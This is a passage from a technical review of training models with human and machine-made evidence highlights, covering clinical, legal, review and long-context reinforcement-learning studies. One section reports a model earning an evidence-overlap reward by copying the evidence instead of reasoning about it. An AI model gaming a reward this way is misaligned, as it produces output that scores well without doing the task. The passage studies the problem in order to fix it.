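Some labels depend on two passages together. A lease might require 60 days' notice, while an attached letter shows that the tenant gave 30. Neither passage alone justifies the label "breach". The mask correctly marks both, but it would look the same if either had been enough. Training that scores each token separately gives a model about half the credit for finding one passage, even though one is useless without the other. The need for all the evidence together may partly explain why Carton and colleagues found that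 missing evidence did much more harm than extra text on MultiRC, where an answer requires two to four sentences.

A label can also depend on something the document lacks. A consent form that never mentions the risk of infection might have the label "incomplete". No words in the form support that label, so the mask is all 0s and teaches an extractor to select nothing. The predictor then gets the same empty input whether the form omits the risk or the extractor missed it. An all-zero mask also looks the same as a missing annotation.

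### Highlights or more reports

Medical records can combine all four difficulties. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, July 2025) tested highlights on 128,649 pathology reports from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah. The models had to identify which of 69 parts of the body the cancer began in. The reports mix the diagnosis with the patient's history and details about the institution.

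Length was only a minor obstacle, because the reports average about 1,000 tokens and the models, based on a version of Longformer trained on medical text, could process up to 4,096.

Specialists at the registries supplied 99,125 highlights, which average 14 words and cover about 4% of a report's words. Metzner and colleagues used each highlight as a separate training example with the same label as its report. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of additional labelled reports, with the same mix of cancer sites. They tested a plain model and one with an extra attention mechanism for finding relevant phrases.

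| Training data | Plain model, accuracy | Plain model, macro F1 | Phrase model, accuracy | Phrase model, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| The same, plus 96,679 highlights | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| The same, plus 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

The highlights raised the plain model's accuracy by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error, while the additional reports raised it by 1.8 points. On the 22,012 test reports, these gains equal about 66 and 400 more correct answers, respectively. Switching to the phrase model without new data raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

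The gap was smaller for the phrase model, where highlights added 0.4 points and more reports added 0.8. Highlights raised its macro F1 by 2.0 points, and more reports raised it by 2.8. The published margins of error for macro F1, about 0.7 points either way, are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if the score were a simple proportion of all the test reports. Macro F1 counts every cancer site equally, and some sites have fewer than ten reports.

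Additional reports had the advantage of containing new cases. The highlights doubled the number of training examples but added only about 2.5% more words, all of which were already in the full reports.

A further experiment suggests that the highlighted words were often unnecessary. Metzner and colleagues trained models on the highlights alone and on reports with the highlighted text deleted, then tested them on full reports. The plain model's accuracy was 0.801 when trained on highlights alone and 0.881 when trained without the highlighted text, close to the 0.885 it reached when trained on full reports. The phrase model scored 0.900 whether or not its training reports included the highlighted text.

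The rest of the report therefore contained nearly everything the models needed. Pathology reports may repeat the evidence in different words, or the models may have used shortcuts, such as details that tend to accompany a particular cancer. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, but either would limit how much a model gains from seeing the expert's chosen words again.

Removing highlights that scored poorly on sufficiency did not reliably help. A mild filter raised the plain model's macro F1 from 0.571 to 0.586, but a stricter one gave 0.580 and lowered the phrase model's score from 0.617 to 0.610.

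Adding only 100, 500 or 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancer sites mostly left overall scores unchanged or slightly lower. Results for individual sites were erratic. For kidney cancer, the plain model's F1 was 0.521 without highlights, 0.554 with 500 and 0.432 with 1,000. For thyroid cancer, its F1 was zero without highlights, despite 1,500 training reports, which suggests a problem other than the lack of highlights.

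### Masks and attention on the same reports

Metzner and colleagues used highlights as extra examples because supervising individual tokens had worked less well in preliminary tests. In one of these tests, the plain model also learned to predict which tokens the specialists had marked, with a weight of 0.25 on that part of the loss. Accuracy stayed at 0.881, the plain model's score on that version of the data, but macro F1 fell from 0.547 to 0.525. In another test, they added an attention layer guided by the masks. This raised accuracy to 0.897 and macro F1 to 0.573, but the phrase model, without any highlights, scored slightly higher on both. They did not report results for the same layer without masks, so the gain could have come from the layer itself.

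The masks were also less precise than the specialists' marks. The researchers lost the position of each highlight when they prepared the data, so they searched the report for the highlighted text and marked every occurrence. This matters most for short highlights. About 17% of the highlights in the training data have only one or two words, including half of the highlights for prostate cancer. If a specialist highlighted "prostate" in the diagnosis, the mask would also mark the word in a sentence about an old, unrelated examination.

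Highlights slightly improved explainability. On 2,446 test reports with highlights, the researchers checked how many of the words specialists had highlighted were among those given the most attention by the phrase model. The overlap was highest after training on reports and highlights together. Training on more reports gave a similar overlap for attention to single words but a lower one for attention to phrases. The overlap measures plausibility and does not show that the model relied on those words.

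### Two limits of the comparison

The highlights came from quality checks on an automatic coding system. Specialists reviewed about 10% of the reports that the system had coded with confidence, and highlighted evidence only when they disagreed with its answer. If a report did not contain the relevant information, they wrote a comment instead. The study left those reports out, so its results don't cover labels that depend on information being absent.

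Every report in the original training set had at least one highlight, so the automatic system had got all of them wrong. Most of the test reports came from the registries' general pool, and at least some of the additional training reports must have come from there too, because only about 82,400 highlighted reports were left over. The additional reports may therefore have helped partly because they resembled the test data more closely, which would make highlights look less useful than they are.

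The comparison also matched highlights and reports by number rather than by expert time. Labelling an additional report means reading nearly 600 words, while a specialist who has just corrected a label can highlight 14 words quickly. If accuracy rose steadily with the number of reports, highlights would be the better use of time for the plain model only if each took less than a sixth of the time needed to label a report, and for the phrase model only if each took less than half. These figures are very rough because the gains from highlights are within the margin of error.

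Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. This is good advice for a cancer registry, whose staff label reports anyway, but it is less certain to suit a project that has run out of documents or can collect highlights while labelling. Metzner and colleagues also agree with Zaidan and colleagues that collecting labels and highlights at the same time gives the most benefit for the effort.

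### Better evidence from a few annotations

An earlier study, *Making Document-Level Information Extraction Right for the Right Reasons* (Tang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021), found a much larger benefit. It trained a model on 327 reports of brain scans to identify whether a report indicated a mass effect, meaning that something such as a tumour was displacing the brain, and whether there was abnormal contrast enhancement. It also used DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts, where the task was to identify how two people, places or other things in a text were related.

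Only 10% of the training examples had marked evidence. People had marked it for DocRED, but a simple program found it for the brain scans by searching for keywords, so the brain scan part of the study does not test human highlights.

Tang and colleagues used the evidence in two ways. One was a loss on attention:

L_attention = −log Σ a_i, summed over the tokens in the evidence

Here a_i is again token i's share of the attention. If annotators mark two sentences and either is enough to support the label, Tang's loss is 0.22 whether one sentence receives 80% of the attention and the other none, or each receives 40%. The model can therefore rely on either sentence, which suits repeated evidence. The squared-error loss that Eilertsen and colleagues used would push attention towards both. However, when a label requires both sentences, Tang's loss does not penalise the model for ignoring one.

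The other method deleted the marked evidence and trained the model to be as uncertain as possible about the remaining text. This discourages shortcuts, but it depends on annotators marking all the evidence. If the deleted sentence is repeated elsewhere in the document, the model learns to be uncertain even when good evidence is present.

To find the model's own evidence, the researchers ranked the sentences by importance and added them one at a time until the model gave its original answer with at least 80% of its original confidence. The table shows results without training on evidence and with both kinds of such training. The evidence score is precision for the brain scans and F1 for DocRED.

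| | Mass effect | Contrast enhancement | DocRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% → 76.7% | 69.5% → 90.8% | 83.0% → 82.7% |
| Label F1 | 42.1 → 60.0 | 60.9 → 87.2 | 66.0 → 66.5 |
| Evidence score | 16.5 → 77.8 | 33.5 → 71.7 | 67.2 → 73.1 |

The evidence improved significantly on all three tasks, but the labels did so only for contrast enhancement. Each brain-scan test used fewer than 70 reports, so the ten-point gain in accuracy for mass effect amounts to about seven reports. On DocRED, which had over 38,000 training examples, the labels hardly changed. This fits the earlier pattern that explanations help most when training data is scarce.

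The attention loss also worked on its own. On mass effect, it raised the evidence score from 16.5 to 65.6 and label F1 from 42.1 to 47.6. Used alone, training with deleted evidence lowered accuracy to 45.3% and label F1 to zero, but adding it to the attention loss improved the results further.

These results are good evidence that a few annotations can help a model choose better evidence in documents with several topics. They are weaker evidence against Metzner's findings on accuracy, because the texts average only about 130 to 200 words and the study did not compare evidence annotations with an equal number of extra labels. The study also avoided the problem of one mask for several labels, because the researchers trained a separate model for each brain-scan feature and gave the DocRED model the names of the two entities whose relation it had to find.

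In about 60% of a sample of errors, the model's label was arguably correct, or its evidence was related to the annotators' but did not quite match it. For example, one DocRED text states that the architect Anton Erhard Martinelli was born in Vienna and died there. The model predicted "place of birth" and selected the sentence about his birth, but this counted as an error because the recorded label was "place of death". About 10% of the errors involved complex reasoning. One text says that the writer Kurt Tucholsky used the pen name Theobald Tiger. The model selected the right sentence for Tiger's date of death but failed to connect that date with Tucholsky's death.

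Four radiology residents marked the evidence in the brain-scan test reports and reached a consensus, but the study gives no agreement score. Their annotation tool could not mark passages with gaps, so for "There is no X, Y, or Z", the instructions were to highlight only the part containing Z as evidence for "no Z". A model trained on such a mask would be given the name of the finding as evidence, but not the word that denies it.

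A label can also depend on something outside the text. Radiologists chose the brain-scan training labels by looking at the images, so a report may not mention the finding its label is based on.

### One mask for each rating

Reviews that rate several things separately are a simpler case of a document with several labels. *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* (Antognini, Musat and Faltings, 2019) gives the example of a hotel review that describes the room as "large, clean, and close to the beach". The word "room" is relevant to the ratings for the room, cleanliness and location, so a method that assigns each word to a single rating loses information.

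Their model gives every word a probability for each rating and one for being irrelevant:

p(irrelevant) + p(room) + p(cleanliness) + p(location) + … = 1

The model could give the word "room" a probability of 0.4 for the room rating and 0.3 each for cleanliness and location. Each rating has its own mask, and the model predicts all the ratings together. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a word that is essential to three ratings cannot count fully towards any of them. The researchers chose settings that assume most words concern only one or two ratings.

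Ordinary training does little to make a model separate the topics, because people who like one thing about a hotel tend to like the rest. The average correlation between ratings was 63% for 140,000 hotel reviews and 72% for nearly 1.6 million beer reviews. A model that predicted only a review's overall sentiment and used it for every rating scored a macro F1 of 85.9 on the hotel reviews.

| Model | Beer, macro F1 | Hotels, macro F1 |
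|---|---|---|
| Overall sentiment only | 73.0 | 85.9 |
| No masks | 76.5 | 90.3 |
| One mask per rating | 78.6 | 89.9 |
| No masks, but given the learned masks as extra information | 78.9 | 90.8 |

The masks matched human judgement well. On 994 beer reviews in which people had labelled the topic of each sentence, 96.6% of the words selected for smell came from sentences about smell. The figure was 81.7% for palate and 96.7% for appearance. The method of Lei and colleagues scored almost as high, at 95.1%, 80.2% and 96.3%, but it needed a separate model for each rating, as well as the less correlated reviews mentioned earlier.

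Antognini and colleagues showed that a model can separate topics within a document when it has a mask for each rating. A project collecting highlights for such a model would have to record which rating each highlight supports. The study used human labels only for testing, so it does not show that human highlights would have improved the model.

### Court cases with one mask for all allegations

The court dataset mentioned earlier lacks that information in its training highlights. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) had models read the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case and predict which of 40 articles of the human rights convention the applicant says a state violated. The average case involves 1.8 alleged violations.

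The training highlights are the paragraphs that the judges cited in their decisions. A program collected these citations, which cover about a quarter of the paragraphs in the training cases. If one paragraph describes a beating by the police and another describes a trial that took nine years, the mask marks both but does not connect the first with the ban on torture or the second with the right to a fair trial.

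Chalkidis and colleagues compared training on these highlights with methods that needed no highlights. The simplest method only penalised the model for selecting more or less than about 30% of the paragraphs. Another also trained the model to select paragraphs that were more useful than a random selection. A legal expert marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 test cases. If the expert marked k paragraphs in a case, the paragraph score is the share of the model's top k paragraphs that the expert also marked.

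| How the model learned to select paragraphs | Paragraph score | Label F1 from the selected paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 35.1 | – |
| Limit on the number of paragraphs | 51.9 | 69.5 |
| Limit and comparison with random selections | 53.6 | 70.5 |
| Supervision on the court's references | 51.4 | 69.2 |

Supervision did no better than limiting the number of paragraphs. The differences among the three trained models are small compared with the variation between runs, so their ranking is uncertain. A model that read all the facts had a label F1 of 73.7.

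One likely reason is the poor quality of the highlights. The expert found that the judges' references were usually incomplete and included paragraphs cited for technical reasons, such as a note that a national court had rejected the applicant's claims. The result is therefore a reason for caution about highlights collected as a by-product of other work, but it does not show how well careful annotation would work.

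The expert also judged that some of the marked paragraphs alone would often have been enough to justify an allegation. A model can therefore lose points for omitting paragraphs that a reader did not need. Since only one expert marked the cases, the study could not measure agreement between annotators. Models also made real mistakes, often selecting mentions of health problems and medical examinations as evidence of torture or ill-treatment even when nothing in them supported the allegation.

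### Where clinical coders agree

Hospital records are harder still because they combine many labels with very long texts. In *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), professional coders assigned billing codes to hospital charts and marked the supporting evidence. A chart contains several documents, such as doctors' notes, scan reports and a summary written when the patient leaves. One team coded charts for hospital billing, and another coded a smaller set for doctors' fees.

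| | Hospital billing | Doctors' fees |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 302 | 52 |
| Average tokens per chart | 19,372 | 11,116 |
| Codes per chart | 11.3 | 31.4 |
| Marked passages per chart | 13.0 | 107.0 |
| Evidence requested | Sufficient | Complete |
| Agreement before discussion (α) | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after discussion (α) | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The marked passages in the hospital-billing charts average only two tokens, so together they cover about 0.15% of a chart. Coders who marked sufficient evidence averaged about 1.2 passages per code, while those who marked complete evidence averaged about 3.4. The two teams followed different coding rules, so the difference between these figures is only a rough guide to how often charts repeat their evidence.

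The agreement figures use Krippendorff's alpha, which, like the kappa scores in ERASER, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For each kind of billing, two coders independently marked the same three charts, then reviewed their differences, and a supervisor settled any that remained. The later figures therefore show that coders could resolve their disagreements, but don't establish that two people working alone would mark the same text.

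One major cause of the low initial scores was that coders had marked the same or similar evidence in different places. Cheng and colleagues argue that such cases should count as agreement. Coders also differed over optional codes, and one of the coders for doctors' fees lacked experience.

A model has the same problem as the coders. If it marks a diagnosis in the doctor's notes but the reference highlight is in the summary, a score based on overlapping tokens counts valid evidence as wrong. The summaries contained 87% of the evidence for hospital billing but only 28% of the evidence for doctors' fees, so a model given only the summaries would miss most of the evidence for doctors' fees.

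Other labels had no evidence in the available record. The hospital had assigned 5,250 codes to the 302 charts, but the new coders found evidence for only 45% of them. More than a third of the charts lacked notes from operations, which accounts for a third of the missing codes. Those codes may have been correct, but a model trained on them would have to predict an operation without the document that describes it. Changes in coding rules may explain some of the other differences.

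Later work has used these highlights mainly to test systems. *Code Like Humans* (2025) evaluates a system of several cooperating AI agents on MDACE, and describes the dataset as one of very few public ones that mark the evidence for codes in long clinical notes. It reports only the agreement after discussion, 0.97 and 0.96. The initial agreement, 0.53 and 0.24, is more relevant for training on highlights from a single coder.

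## Machine-made evidence labels for long texts

Having experts highlight long documents is expensive, so researchers training language models on them often have another model mark the evidence, much as they have models write explanations for short tasks. These labels are usually coarser than human highlights, marking which passages a question depends on but not which words.

### Building a question around its evidence

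Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, made 46,000 training examples from books, research papers and computer code, with 8,000 to 64,000 tokens in each document. Their process has five steps:

1. A program splits the document into 64 passages, cutting only at the ends of sentences or lines.
2. It groups passages with similar content.
3. Qwen3-235B, a large language model, reads four of the groups separately. For each group it writes three questions with answers and lists the passages each answer needs.
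4. The same model grades all twelve candidates from 1 to 10 for clarity, correctness and relevance of the evidence. The researchers keep the best one, or none if the best scores below 9.
5. Before training a model, they remove the questions it can already answer.

One question is why the Mehrikans, a people in the novel *The Last American*, disappeared despite defeating a European fleet. The recorded evidence is passages 3, 29, 59 and 61, which cover the climate, disease, the greed that caused the war and the battle. Passage 29 also describes the climate, so a reader could probably answer the question without passage 3.

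About 51,000 documents entered this process and 46,000 came out with a question. The final grade was therefore a fairly weak filter, removing only about a tenth of the documents, although it was applied to the best of twelve candidates.

In *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), Fang, Shen and colleagues first pick one to three short passages at random as evidence, then have a model write a question that those passages answer. A model answers the question again from the same passages, and the researchers keep the question only if the two answers match. In *LongForge* (2026), by contrast, a model reads the whole document and has to write questions that combine evidence from several places.

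A question that seems to need several passages may have an easier route. Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, filtered out such questions when they reused 3,000 of Chen's examples, choosing documents of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens with two to five evidence passages. They measured how much a set of passages E helps a small language model predict the correct answer:

V(E) = [loss(no passages) − loss(E)] / loss(no passages)

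The loss is averaged over the tokens of the correct answer. Suppose a question has two evidence passages, and the loss is 2.0 with neither, 1.9 with either one alone and 0.5 with both. Each passage alone reduces the loss by 5%, so its value is 0.05, while the pair reduces it by 75% and has a value of 0.75. Gao and Marttinen discarded a question if a single passage provided more than 80% of the value of all the evidence. They would keep this question, because each passage alone provides only about 7% of the pair's value.

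### Rewarding the right passages

Models mostly learn from these labels through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The simplest reward depends only on the final answer.

Chen and colleagues prove that a model learns little from this reward about finding evidence when an answer needs several passages. The training signal for selecting one passage shrinks as the model becomes less likely to have already selected the others that make it useful. If an answer needs four passages and the model selects each independently with a probability of 20%, then when it selects one, it has also selected the other three only 0.8% of the time.

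Their solution has the model list passages before answering and rewards the list as well:

reward = A + 0.1 · F + 0.9 · A · F

A is the reward for the answer, taken here as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. F compares the list with the recorded evidence and gives recall more weight than precision:

F = 5 · precision · recall / (4 · precision + recall)

If the model lists four passages and three are among the four recorded ones, F is 0.75. The total reward is then 1.75 with a correct answer but only 0.075 with a wrong one, so the model gains little from finding evidence unless it also answers correctly.

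On LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents, this reward beat answer-only training by 3.8 to 6.7 percentage points. Accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 32.4% with answer-only training, for Llama-3.1-8B, 38.6% compared with 32.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and 46.5% compared with 39.8% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Rewarding only the list of passages produced quick early gains, but performance later declined.

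Chen and colleagues also retrained the smaller Qwen model on candidates with middling and poor grades. Accuracy fell from 38.6% to 36.6% with the middling candidates and 34.8% with the poor ones, still above the 32.4% from answer-only training on the best candidates. Imperfect labels can therefore be useful, though the grades also reflect the quality of the questions and answers.

*DocTrace* reports a smaller gain from an evidence reward. Its developers first fine-tuned a model on machine-made evidence and answers for documents with page images. Further training that rewarded only the choice of pages, with partial credit for nearby pages, raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.5%.

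Other designs have the model quote its evidence word for word, including those in *LongR* (2026) and *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026).

### Rewarding changes to the evidence

Comparing a list with recorded evidence gives no credit for correcting a mistake along the way. In Gao and Marttinen's method, the model can add a passage to its evidence, drop one or explain how two passages fit together before it answers. The reward for adding a passage has two parts:

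add reward = 0.6 · (immediate change in V, limited to ±0.3) + 0.4 · (loss of V if the passage left the final evidence)

In the earlier example, adding the first passage raises V by only 0.05. But removing it from the final pair would lower V by 0.70, so its reward is 0.6 · 0.05 + 0.4 · 0.70 = 0.31. Without the second term, the model would get almost no reward for finding a passage that becomes useful only later.

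The reward for dropping a passage is the resulting change in V, also limited to ±0.3. The reward for linking two passages measures how much more they are worth together than separately. For the pair in the example, it is 0.75 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.65.

These rewards need only the correct answer and the small model, kept fixed during training, that calculates V. None of them uses the recorded evidence. The researchers used that evidence to help select questions and build long inputs, and to calculate the reward for a competing method, which rewards the answer plus the overlap (F1) between the model's final evidence and the recorded evidence.

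Each cell below gives the score with the answer reward alone, then with the overlap reward, then with the rewards for changes to the evidence.

| Model | LongBench v2 | LongReason | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 → 33.0 → 36.6 | 49.5 → 50.6 → 55.6 | 81.9 → 82.6 → 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.8 → 40.1 → 43.5 | 66.3 → 67.6 → 71.6 | 79.9 → 81.8 → 85.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.5 → 44.6 → 48.8 | 80.9 → 82.4 → 84.5 | 84.8 → 87.0 → 91.1 |

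The overlap reward added 0.7 to 2.2 points to answer-only training, and the new rewards added another 1.7 to 5.0. The new format for handling evidence cannot explain the second gain, because average scores changed by at most 0.2 points when the researchers gave the model the same actions but kept the overlap reward.

An overlap reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on LongBench v2 by 3.8 points in Chen and colleagues' study but by only 1.0 in Gao and Marttinen's. Chen and colleagues had about five times as many training examples and gave recall more weight. The overlap reward was also their own method but a baseline for Gao and Marttinen, and researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully. One point on LongBench v2 is about five questions, so the 1.0-point gain is close to the noise.

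### Reducing repetitive copying

Fang and colleagues used evidence labels to address a different problem. Models that reason at length often copy large parts of the input into their reasoning. They measured copying as the share of short token sequences in the reasoning that also occur in the input. On arithmetic problems hidden in 64,000 tokens of text, 52.7% of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning were copies.

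Copying went with failure. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 55% to 64% of the problems correctly when less than 40% of its reasoning was copied, but 11% or fewer when the share was higher. Its correct attempts copied more from the evidence and less from everything else. The researchers therefore rewarded one kind of copying and penalised the other:

reward = A + 0.1 · overlap with evidence − 0.3 · overlap with other text

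For this reward they counted three-token sequences. Suppose two correct attempts both have a 30% overlap with the evidence, but the first has a 20% overlap with the other text and the second has 5%. Their rewards are 0.970 and 1.015. The difference is small but can still guide training, because two correct attempts get the same answer reward.

The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's average scores on four tests with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and five with inputs of up to 128,000.

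| Reward | Up to 32,000 tokens | Up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| Answer and evidence overlap | 73.4 | 61.9 |
| Answer and penalty for other text | 72.0 | – |
| All three | 81.3 | 74.8 |

The two evidence terms, the overlap reward and the penalty, were each harmful without the other. A model can earn the overlap reward by repeating the evidence instead of reasoning about it. A larger model trained with that reward but without the penalty wrote 5,727 tokens of reasoning per question on RULER, compared with 2,808 after answer-only training and 2,066 with all three terms. The penalty alone probably discouraged the model from quoting anything.

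The two larger models scored 1.5 to 2.8 points higher with the full reward than with answer-only training. These gains are only partly due to labels from a language model, because 2,000 of the 3,200 training problems came from programs that generate puzzles and record the evidence exactly.

Another control would give each question a different question's evidence labels, as Ross and colleagues did with shuffled explanations. This would show how much of the gain depends on marking the right passages.

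### Approximate labels for a retriever

A retriever ranks passages by relevance so that another model only has to read the best ones. Training one requires questions with known evidence, but NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, does not label the evidence. In *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) created approximate evidence labels for 27,117 of its questions. Unlike Chen's model-written questions, these questions were written before anyone looked for evidence.

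The researchers searched each story three times, using the question, the answer, and both together, and combined the results by voting. A language model that was given the answer then selected the supporting passages from the top ten. It kept an average of 2.3 passages per question.

In a check on 20 books, answers based on the selected passages had a slightly higher F1 than answers based on the whole book (52.91 compared with 50.79), using about a thirtieth of the text. The passages were therefore usually sufficient. However, the search used the correct answer, so it may have favoured passages that contain the answer's wording over passages that justify it.

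Training on the labels still improved the retriever on texts outside its training data. On Chinese detective novels, the average share of relevant passages it found rose from 41.1% to 51.1%, and to 59.5% when it was also given a summary of the whole book.

### Where human marks remain

Existing human marks are still useful as training data. In HotpotQA, crowd workers marked the sentences that support each answer. *MEMO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used these marks and recorded evidence from other datasets to train a small extractor that selects text for a larger model. When the larger model could receive only 128 tokens, the extractor raised the share of exactly correct answers from 47.49% to 53.56%.

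That gain mostly shows the value of selecting text when input length is limited. Without the limit, the same model scored 58.43% on the unselected text, which averaged only 254 tokens.

Researchers can turn such short examples into long ones by adding irrelevant passages. *LongTraceRL* (2026) warns that randomly chosen passages are easy to filter out. Gao and Marttinen therefore added model-written passages that share names or relations with the real evidence but lead to a wrong conclusion.

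Researchers also use human highlights to test machine-selected evidence. In Jarolím and colleagues' fact-checking study of 186 Czech and Slovak examples, the best models agreed with one set of human highlights more than the two human sets agreed with each other. This comparison excludes invalid outputs, which made up 61.8% of the worst model's results.

Every model agreed more closely with the highlights people made in one annotation tool than with those made in the other. A model's score can therefore depend on how the researchers collected the highlights.

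Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) compared the two kinds of labels as training data in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*. They fine-tuned an NLI model on 10% of the human highlights in three ERASER datasets, then used it to label evidence to train an extractor. The table shows how well the extractor's sentences matched human highlights (F1).

| Dataset | Extractor trained on human labels | Extractor trained on machine labels |
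|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.4 | 80.1 |
| MultiRC | 64.1 | 56.4 |
| BoolQ | 76.0 | 29.6 |

Machine labels were nearly as good as human ones on FEVER but failed on BoolQ, where human highlights can cover six consecutive sentences. The NLI model processed each sentence separately and excluded those that seemed unrelated to the question on their own.

### What the substitute costs

A labelling model can make mistakes that its own checks do not catch. In Chen's pipeline, one model wrote the questions, chose the evidence and graded the results, so it could approve its own misreadings. *DocTrace* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark evidence and GPT-5.5 to check it. Using a second model should catch more errors, but both models can still make the same mistake.

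Machine labels can also be incomplete, like the human highlights discussed earlier. If a trial article reports a drug's effect in both the abstract and the results, and Fang's program chooses the passage from the results, training would penalise the model for quoting the abstract. Fang and colleagues exempt token sequences that occur in both places, but the exemption does not help if the abstract uses different words.

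Building questions around known evidence also limits what a model learns. Fang and colleagues accept only answers that are a single number or phrase, but a doctor may need to weigh conflicting results or notice that an article never reports a side effect. Pipelines can include some of these cases. The training data for *DocTrace*, for example, contains unanswerable questions, and accuracy on such questions rose from 25.8% to 70.5%.

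None of these methods ensures that the marked passages are those an expert would cite. Gao and Marttinen's V measures how much a passage helps a small model predict the answer, so a passing remark that repeats the answer could score higher than the analysis that supports the answer. They warn that the model's evidence is not guaranteed to be a faithful explanation. *DocTrace* does better on a direct test of faithfulness. Hiding the cited evidence changed 82.8% of its correct answers, while hiding other evidence changed 9.6%. This shows that the model depended on the evidence it cited, but an expert might still have chosen different evidence.

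Checking a sample against expert marks would cost far less than having experts mark the whole training set. At the $13 per article that DeYoung and colleagues paid, exhaustive highlights for 200 trial articles would cost $2,600.
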